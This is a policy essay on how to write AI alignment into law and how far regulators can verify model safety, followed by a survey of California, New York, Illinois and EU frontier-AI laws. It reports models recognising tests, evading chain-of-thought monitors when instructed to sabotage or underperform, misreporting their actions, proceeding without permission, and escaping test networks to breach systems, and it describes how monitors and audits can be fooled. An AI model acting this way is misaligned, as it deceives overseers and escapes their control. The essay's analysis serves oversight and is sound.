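Unjust laws are the most serious problem for aligning AI with the law. In a country that blocks foreign news sites, a legally aligned assistant might have to enforce the block. Kolt and colleagues think an AI system should clearly refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery, but find less extreme cases harder. A system that chose which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law. One possible answer is to rely on international human rights, though governments disagree about what those require.

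Kazeev and Phan offer a partial compromise based on honesty. They would let a developer obey an order to leave something out, as with the EU's "right to be forgotten", provided it discloses the restriction as far as the law allows. They would not let a model assert what it represents as false. If a government insisted on false statements, the developer would have to obey or leave the market. Existing law can stop an agency from inventing its own meaning of alignment, but it does not protect against a legislature that passes a bad law.

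### Listing forbidden failures

Criminal codes mostly list what people must not do, without describing a good citizen. A statute on AI could do the same, for example by forbidding developers to release a model that copies itself to outside computers, disables its monitors, hides what it has done, or keeps working after being told to stop. SB 53 partly covers such behavior by including a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control among the catastrophic risks it addresses.

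People with opposing politics could usually agree on whether one of these things had happened. Such a list would also help with Patel's hardest example, the model that refuses on moral grounds to help prosecute a government's opponents. A model that openly refuses and then stops leaves the operator in control and able to use another tool, unlike one that secretly sabotages the work. A legislature could forbid covert resistance while explicitly allowing open refusal, which would make it much harder for an official to ban models with moral limits as an "autonomy risk".

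"Control" would still need a definition. If a user tells an agent to continue and the developer tells it to stop, it must disobey one of them. The statute could give priority to any order to stop, whether it comes from the user or the developer. That rule would be clear, but it would let a developer stop an agent that a hospital was using in the middle of an operation, so the drafters might want exceptions. A list of failures can also omit a serious danger, as Amodei says Anthropic's own safety policy did, and a model that commits none of the listed failures may still give terrible advice.

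### How vague terms in other laws acquired a meaning

Legislatures have often used words as loose as "aligned". Courts gave "reasonable care" a meaning case by case, and they could look at what competent people normally did. English courts, for example, have generally held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment. But judges kept the power to overrule common practice. In 1928 two American tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand still found the owners at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new equipment.

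"Public interest" has had a less stable history in broadcasting. Since 1934, the Federal Communications Commission has had to license American broadcasters according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In 1949 it decided that the public interest required stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues. In 1987 a commission with different members concluded that this policy harmed the public interest and abandoned it, although Congress had not changed the words. Both decisions had serious arguments behind them, but the term gave the commissioners, who are appointed by the president, little basis for choosing between them.

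The category of "unfair" practices was at first equally open. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission power over them in 1938, and in the 1970s the agency relied partly on that power to propose sweeping limits on television advertising to children. After a political backlash, the commission published a narrower test in 1980, which Congress wrote into law in 1994. A practice now counts as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The commission may not rely mainly on its own view of public policy. The test still requires judgement, but a company can now dispute an identifiable injury. The narrower test does not apply to "deceptive" practices, the category the commission planned to use against models with an ideological bias, according to Cato.

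As a legal standard, "aligned with human welfare" looks more like "public interest" than "reasonable care". It covers every effect of a model on everyone, and developers have no settled practice that a court could consult. An agency could issue guidance to narrow it, but the next administration could replace that guidance. "Reasonable care" is more promising for a particular task, such as isolating a test network, because security engineers already know a good deal about how to do it. Kolt and colleagues hope that legal methods of interpretation can also clarify the principles developers give their models. But precedent takes time to build, and American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to follow.

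### The statute, redrafted

A legislature that took these lessons seriously might replace its single sentence with something like this:

1. A developer shall publish the document it uses to shape its model's behaviour, explain how it combined conflicting ratings from the people who judged the model's answers, and report how often the model breaks the document's main rules in tests.
2. A developer shall take reasonable care, in testing as well as after release, to prevent its model from entering computer systems without permission, continuing after an authorised order to stop, or disabling or deceiving the people and software that monitor it.
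3. A model that openly declines a task does not for that reason breach section 2.
4. The agency shall publish criteria with worked examples before it enforces this law, and shall give written reasons that a court can review. It shall not treat a model's political or moral opinions as evidence of a breach.

This version drops the words "welfare" and "aligned". Under it, an administration could not block a model for calling its tariffs misguided or for openly refusing to help with surveillance. The attack on Hugging Face would fall under section 2 even though OpenAI had not released the agents, and a court could compare OpenAI's precautions with those that competent security engineers take. Because the standard is "reasonable care", a developer would not be liable for a rare failure that nobody could have prevented, but it would be liable if it had ignored warnings.

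"Deceiving" is the least certain word in the draft, because a false report may come from a mistake and a court cannot question a model under oath about what it believed. Kazeev and Phan suggest comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities when testers reword a question. If this works, it would give the word a technical meaning, though judges would need experts to apply it.

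The redraft also does far less than the original promised. It would not prevent an AI companion from making a teenager lonelier, or specify whether the companion should tell her parents about suicidal thoughts. It would do little about a model that faithfully helps a criminal. A legislature could address criminal use through narrow limits on models' dangerous abilities, and the harms to the teenager through specific rules for companions, which it would have to debate and vote on.

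A drafter can specify alignment where somebody has set a boundary in advance and an observer can see whether a model crossed it. Such boundaries include limits on which systems a model may enter, orders to stop, and the firmer rules a developer has written for its model. Honesty is a borderline case, because specifying it depends on better measurement. No definition can settle how to weigh one person's welfare against another's, or liberty against safety, so the law can only decide who makes those choices and how others may challenge them. Legislators who want to mention human welfare can do so in the preamble, where it would explain the law's purpose without giving an agency anything to enforce.

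## Whether a regulator could verify that a model is safe or aligned

A legislature can forbid developers from releasing a model that breaks into other people's computers, and most people would agree on what that means. But an agency that must approve the model before release still needs evidence of how it will behave, including in situations nobody has tested. A mathematical proof would be the best evidence because it would cover every situation.

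### What a proof can cover

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. Such a property depends only on what a program does, such as "never prints a password". The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or none has.

Suppose an agency had a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever print a password. An engineer could take any program, P, and write a second program that runs P, hides its output, and prints a password once P finishes. The checker would flag the second program exactly when P eventually finishes. The agency could therefore use the checker to find out whether any given program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

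*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI and sketches a model that would fool any verifier. Such arguments usually imagine a model that runs the verifier on itself, then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can decide whether a fully general AI has any non-trivial alignment property. It adds that an AI system could be safe even if its safety can't be proved within a given formal framework, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent framework rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

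These results matter less to a regulator than they seem to. Rice proved that no method works on every program, but an agency would examine only a few models and could refuse any that came without a proof. It would reject some safe models, but it would not need a method that works on every program. Engineers also write some software in restricted ways that make a proof possible. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz gives the example of Amazon's cloud, where proofs show that one customer's program cannot break out of its container and affect another's.

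A language model is not an arbitrary program either. It does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word or part of a word and stops at a maximum length, so an inspector with unlimited time could try every prompt. But if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, the number of prompts 1,000 entries long is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰,

and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For a chatbot, then, the obstacle is size rather than logic. An agent that can store files and use other computers has no such fixed limit, so it comes closer to the programs Rice had in mind.

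*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says that some restricted systems may be verifiable, but that a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use is unlikely. A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* assumes a hypothetical verifier with a function that judges whether each answer is aligned. Nobody has such a function for human welfare, so an agency could not enforce the one-line statute even with unlimited computing power.

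### Proving things about what AI makes

In 2024 some researchers hoped to get guarantees by restricting how people use powerful AI. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ran Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees. Nora Ammann, its current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that its team also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that requires such guarantees.

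To apply the method to a power grid, engineers would describe the grid in equations and write a specification, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI system would design a controller for the grid and write a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program would then check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that designed the controller.

Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, and the method relies on this. A pendulum slows down because friction keeps reducing its energy. An AI system might find a similar quantity for the grid, one that falls after any disturbance until the grid is stable again. Finding it could take an enormous search, but a checker would only have to confirm that it always falls. Ammann hopes AI can find such quantities, known as Lyapunov functions, for systems too complicated for people to analyse by hand.

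Labenz told Dalrymple that he had never understood how to get from proofs about small components to safety on a large scale, especially when the components include neural networks. He also worried that the method only moved his uncertainty from the AI to the equations describing the world. Dalrymple replied that the equations would come from established science, which is simple enough for a great many scientists to audit with AI's help. A proof would then show that a disaster is unlikely if the science is right. This is a good answer for a power grid, but we have no comparable equations for how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager.

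Dalrymple also accepts that the method would work for only a limited part of the economy. To stop a dangerous AI from slipping something harmful into its answer, people would have to specify the problem so tightly that it had only one solution. He estimates that such problems account for 5–12% of GDP.

The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA stopped selecting a team to build specialised AI for this work because ordinary frontier models were acquiring the necessary abilities sooner than expected. It would instead expand its tools for proving properties of software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a provably secure firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. By May 2026 he had left, and Ammann wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers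 had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

Dalrymple still thinks the original plan is technically possible. He gave up on it because it required every country with enough computing power to cooperate, and he believes China's effort to make its own advanced chips has ruled that out. He has also become more optimistic about AI and puts the risk of catastrophe below 5%, partly because recent models gave wise answers to his philosophical questions. But he admits that he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else, so a regulator could not use it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* objects that the hardest problem, aligning AI that is smarter than people, has not been addressed.

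The surviving parts of the programme could help a regulator modestly. An agency could require proof that the software isolating AI agents meets its specification, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The agency would have to read the specification closely, because a proof does not protect against dangers the specification leaves out. Ammann adds that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system actually in use.

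### How far clean tests can go

Without a proof about the model, an agency can run it many times and count failures. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p* and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same limit applies to flight hours without a failure. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 1 in a million at the same confidence takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

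A model that really fails once in 1,000 trials still has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test. If a developer tested 20 versions of such a model, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The agency would therefore have to know about every attempt, including those the developer abandoned.

Testers can often run 3,000 trials, but making them independent is harder. If they write 30 scenarios and reword each a hundred times, a model that handles one version will probably handle most of the others. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

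Random testing can also miss rare triggers. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a request contains a particular combination of words that occurs once in 10 million requests. Three million random trials would have only a 26% chance of including that combination, but a criminal who discovered it could use it in every request.

Conditions also change after testing. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful with each action, it will almost always pass a ten-action test. Over a job of 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring that covers whole tasks. The new tests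 will help with similar failures, but the episode shows that a change in task length can make earlier results unreliable.

### When a model recognises the test

Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. This evaluation awareness affects the statistics directly. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it thinks a task is real, recognises a share *a* of the tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Only *n*(1 − *a*) trials then reveal anything, so a clean result supports a limit of about

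3 / (*n*(1 − *a*)).

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 trials, only 300 count, and the limit is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 99.9%, only about three count, and the result is nearly worthless.

An agency could correct for this if it knew *a*, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers usually look for remarks about being tested in the model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and OpenAI reported that such recognition had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. The true rate may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo had early access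 to Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A model that recognises a test may behave worse in it than in real use. Labenz asked Dalrymple why Anthropic's Claude models were ruthless in simulated businesses, although many people consider them well aligned. Dalrymple blamed a training method in which the model is told that it is in an evaluation where breaking things is acceptable. He thinks this taught Claude that tests are games. If he is right, such tests overstate the danger in real use. An agency that saw only the scores could not tell whether they overstated or understated the danger.

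One response is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its instructions.

These results are encouraging, but the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the monitors catch. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times. If the monitors catch 80 cases from the first and 40 from the second, the second will appear twice as safe. This possibility matters for Astra because OpenAI also found its reasoning harder to monitor. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and was less likely to include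 incriminating information. It could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to sabotage a task or underperform.

OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text. Those tests don't show that the model would choose to evade monitors without being told to, but a regulator that relies on monitors needs to know whether they would work against a model that did. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

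Tests are more convincing when a model fails them. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and that it went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission (Zvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). A company can recognise such a problem without knowing how often the model recognises tests. An agency could likewise hold back a model over a failure that outsiders can reproduce, but it should be much slower to certify a model for passing.

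### Testing the auditors

An auditor may look for a hidden tendency that ordinary tests miss. Auditors' success at this is hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of a real model's faults. Researchers can instead test auditors on models built with known faults. For *AuditBench* (2026), Conmy, Bowman and colleagues built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and trained them not to confess. They then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and measured how often it found the hidden behaviour.

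Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator when it had to decide how to use them. The most effective tools used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model. The behaviour that researchers had implanted was easier to find when the model had learned it from synthetic documents than from demonstrations, and better training against detection made the audit harder.

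An agency could use such a collection to examine auditors before relying on them. Suppose that 10% of models have a certain hidden fault, and that an auditor finds it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has the fault is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4%.

The audit has reduced the estimated risk by more than half, which may justify its cost, but it has not shown that the model is free of the fault. The 60% also comes from artificial cases, and the experiment cannot show whether a tendency that develops by accident during training is easier or harder to find than one that researchers put there. The 10% is even harder to estimate because nobody knows how common such faults are.

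### Building a safety case

Since no single test is enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies and governments use them too.

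A safety case starts with a claim, such as "The agents in this training run will not damage any computer system outside the company." The argument divides the claim into parts that people can examine separately: the agents have no route to the internet; if they find one, a monitor will detect it; and staff will stop them before they do serious damage. As evidence, the company might offer the results of attempts to break out of the network and records of drills in which it planted violations and timed the response.

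Reviewers then try to rebut the argument. One might notice that the agents can use a store of saved web pages on a server that connects to the internet. The company would have to remove the store, show that the agents cannot reach the internet through it, or accept that the first part of its argument fails. A reviewer might also point out that all the planted violations were of the same type. Such gaps are easier to find in a structured written argument than in a long report that lists every test the company ran.

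In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because the complexity that comes with new abilities makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

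The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the proposed safeguards. Under these proposals, developers would track whether models recognise tests, and set a level of recognition at which work stops. The automated systems that assign rewards would not have access to the model's chain of thought, since a model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well. Developers would store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. A live monitoring system would be able to pause a run automatically and alert the employee on duty.

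OpenAI also proposed recording dissent within the company. According to Zvi, its guidelines ask for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for public disclosure after incidents. Zvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would like developers to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would give a regulator much more information, because near misses are more common than disasters. It would also require someone to decide whether a failed action was an attempt to break the rules or a mistake.

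The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or by customers. They do not settle what counts as enough evidence, and *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, also lists open research questions about method. An agency that demanded a safety case today could check whether each part of the argument has evidence behind it, but would have no agreed standard for how strong that evidence must be.

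On 30 November OpenAI proposed applying a similar principle across the industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each capability threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

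exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values for this number because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An agency could make the figures verifiable and comparable by running every company's model on the same secret text. It would need other tests to detect the improvements they miss, since a model could become much better at attacking computers without predicting text any better.

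### What a test of the controls could have caught

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why an agency might inspect a company's safeguards as well as its models. Nobody was monitoring the AI agents involved, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they reached the production systems that serve Hugging Face's customers.

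A test of the model might have revealed that the agents were skilled at hacking and unusually persistent, but it could not have revealed a way out of the test network or the lack of monitoring, because those were facts about OpenAI's systems and staff. An inspector could have checked for both by trying to reach the internet from inside the network, and by planting a harmless violation and timing how long someone took to respond.

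OpenAI addressed many such weaknesses in its August response, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing access rights and removed shared services that agents might exploit. For models at least as capable as Sol, it began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. The monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

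An inspector could check those times with a drill, but meeting them would not guarantee safety, because an agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in an hour. The monitors also have to find rare events without overwhelming the staff. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. For every 100,000 actions, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine alerts first, so a drill would have to test those investigators too.

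Some attacks are hard for monitors to catch. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or document for an AI agent to read. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites research in which detectors did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the surrounding context. According to the same research, fixed rules either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. A regulator should therefore ask which attacks a monitor has been tested against, because a high overall detection rate may come mostly from catching easy ones.

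Inspections of controls can also miss things. In September, after the August changes, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, says developers should train frontier models without live internet access and describes having the company's strongest models continually try to escape from the network. This is a better test than a yearly visit from a human inspector, but it shows only that today's models did not find a way out, so the company has to repeat it with each more capable model.

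Isolation is also less useful after release, because customers want agents that can browse the web and work with their files. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, but on alignment and other system controls as models gain wider access. A regulator could therefore get fairly good evidence that a training run is contained, but after release it would have to rely more on the model's own behaviour, for which the evidence is weaker.

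By late 2026, an outsider with full access to a company's models and systems could verify roughly the following:

| Developer's claim | Can an outsider verify it? | Method | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one that testers examined | Yes | Compare digital fingerprints of the files | New tools or standing instructions can change its behaviour |
| A firewall meets its written specification | Yes, if engineers built it to allow a proof | Check the proof | The specification may omit a danger |
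| Test agents cannot reach the internet | In part | Try to break out, with help from strong models | A more capable model may find a gap |
| Monitors detect violations and staff stop them in time | In part | Plant violations and time the response | Real violations may look different |
| The model cannot carry out a given cyberattack | In part: one success disproves the claim | Have skilled testers try to get it to succeed | The testers or the model may have underperformed |
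| The model fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests | In part | Run at least 3,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure | Use may change, and the model may recognise the tests |
| The yearly risk of a catastrophe is below one in a million | No | Safety cases can only organise the evidence | Rare triggers, criminals and unknown abilities |
| The model has no hidden harmful tendencies | No | Audits can find some of them | Nobody knows how many they miss |
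| The model is aligned with human welfare | No | None | No agreed definition to test against |

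## What existing laws and agreements require

By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI that require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and tell the truth about it. None of the three laws requires a model to be safe or aligned. An outsider with access to a company's records can check most of what the laws do require. The European Union requires more, and gives its officials more say over whether a company has done enough. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 mentions alignment but creates no legal duty.

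### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's proposal. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500m in the previous year.

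The central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
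- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law does not define "material" or "control", so a court might have to.

Under SB 53, lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. It therefore offers little protection against the government uses of AI that worry Patel.

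Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risk that models used inside the company get around oversight. The law does not set the thresholds or safeguards itself. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

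The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The law excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $50bn in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

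This leaves state officials little opportunity to use the law politically. They cannot stop a release, and the definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on the opinions a model expresses. The attorney general chooses which companies to sue but has to persuade a court. Each year the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers, but only the legislature can adopt them. This process is slower than the agency updates that Winter and Bullock prefer, and harder to use against one company.

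A developer bound by its own plan has a reason to promise little. SB 53 offsets this incentive only slightly, by requiring the developer to publish a justification whenever it materially changes its framework.

### How "unreasonable risk" disappeared

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have set an outcome standard. It would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties. To enforce that, someone would have had to estimate the probability of an event that had never happened and decide whether it was too high.

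When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected mainly to its scope. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He then appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out their recommendations, "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the experts strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, which may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, to try again.

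The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant about 100 serious injuries or $1bn in damage. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the ban as applying when the developer itself determined that the risk was unreasonable. On that reading, the ban would mostly have applied to companies that admitted the danger and released the model anyway.

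The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which she described in an approval memorandum. In 2026 the legislature replaced the whole text. The new version contains no ban on dangerous releases, but it sets a lower threshold for critical harm, using California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The version signed in December required at least 100 deaths or $1bn in damage, according to the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But the earlier version covered companies that had spent over $100m on computing power, while the replacement applies its main duties only to companies with $500m in revenue, so a well-funded developer with few customers could now avoid publishing a framework.

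A simple explanation for these changes is that companies had less reason to fight process duties. According to the findings at the start of both laws, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so legislators were making an existing practice compulsory. This fits CSIS's observation that the bills that became law resembled what companies already did. The difficulty of verification is a plausible but less simple explanation, and it was not the main ground of Newsom's veto.

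Both laws leave other legal duties in place, so someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence and ask a court to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Neither state requires an official to decide this before a model is released.

### New York's registration and Illinois's audits

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The Act does not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These state laws therefore place the duty on a model's creator and avoid the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues found could backfire.

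New York's law gives officials more to enforce than California's. In New York, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas in California it must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. Repeat violations in New York can carry penalties of $3m each.

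New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to apply the law. The office can write regulations and consider extra reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of the office's costs before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

The statute gives no power to reject a developer because of how its model behaves, so filing a statement is only a little like getting a licence. The only contents the statute lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the statement must also include whatever else the office requires, so a hostile office could demand burdensome information. The specific penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day after a hearing, or $365,000 a year, which is too little to deter a large developer,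 so the requirement would be a poor way to punish one.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside verification. Its SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. Most provisions take effect in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor take effect a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

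According to the law firm Cooley's client guide, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an independent firm must audit each large developer every year. The auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, assesses its internal controls and identifies any material departures from the requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

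The auditor mainly checks whether the company complied with the act. If a developer commits in its framework to run three tests for help with bioweapons before each release, the auditor can check whether the company ran them, who saw the results and whether anyone ignored a bad one. But the company could pass the audit even if the tests were too easy to pass. Cooley expects auditors also to examine judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work, which would make the audit more useful and leave the auditor more to decide. How far auditors go will depend partly on the requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are not yet settled for frontier AI.

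Companies have a reason to keep the audit narrow, because a candid report of a serious weakness would help the public but could create legal problems for the company. The law firm Cooley warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" or evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to review which documents legal privilege would protect.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, address the shortage of qualified auditors. Under SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The verification organisations may charge market rates, but their payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors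 by January 2029, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that date, only registered auditors may sell audits that the law covers.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organisation. A company might still hire one because a court can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm. Under the negligence formula, an audit could help show that the company had looked for and taken cheap precautions. The state agency will have to interpret loose terms such as "integrity" and "objectivity" when it decides whether to suspend an organisation. While audits remain voluntary in California, a biased decision would hurt the auditor much more than the developer.

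The first developers under SB 315 will need auditors in 2028, a year before California's register has to open. A federal rule could replace parts of the system. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois must accept equivalent or stricter federal requirements on incident reports, risk mitigation and audits in place of its own. California and New York allow such substitution only for incident reports.

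### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and also has rules for general-purpose models. These rules target "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

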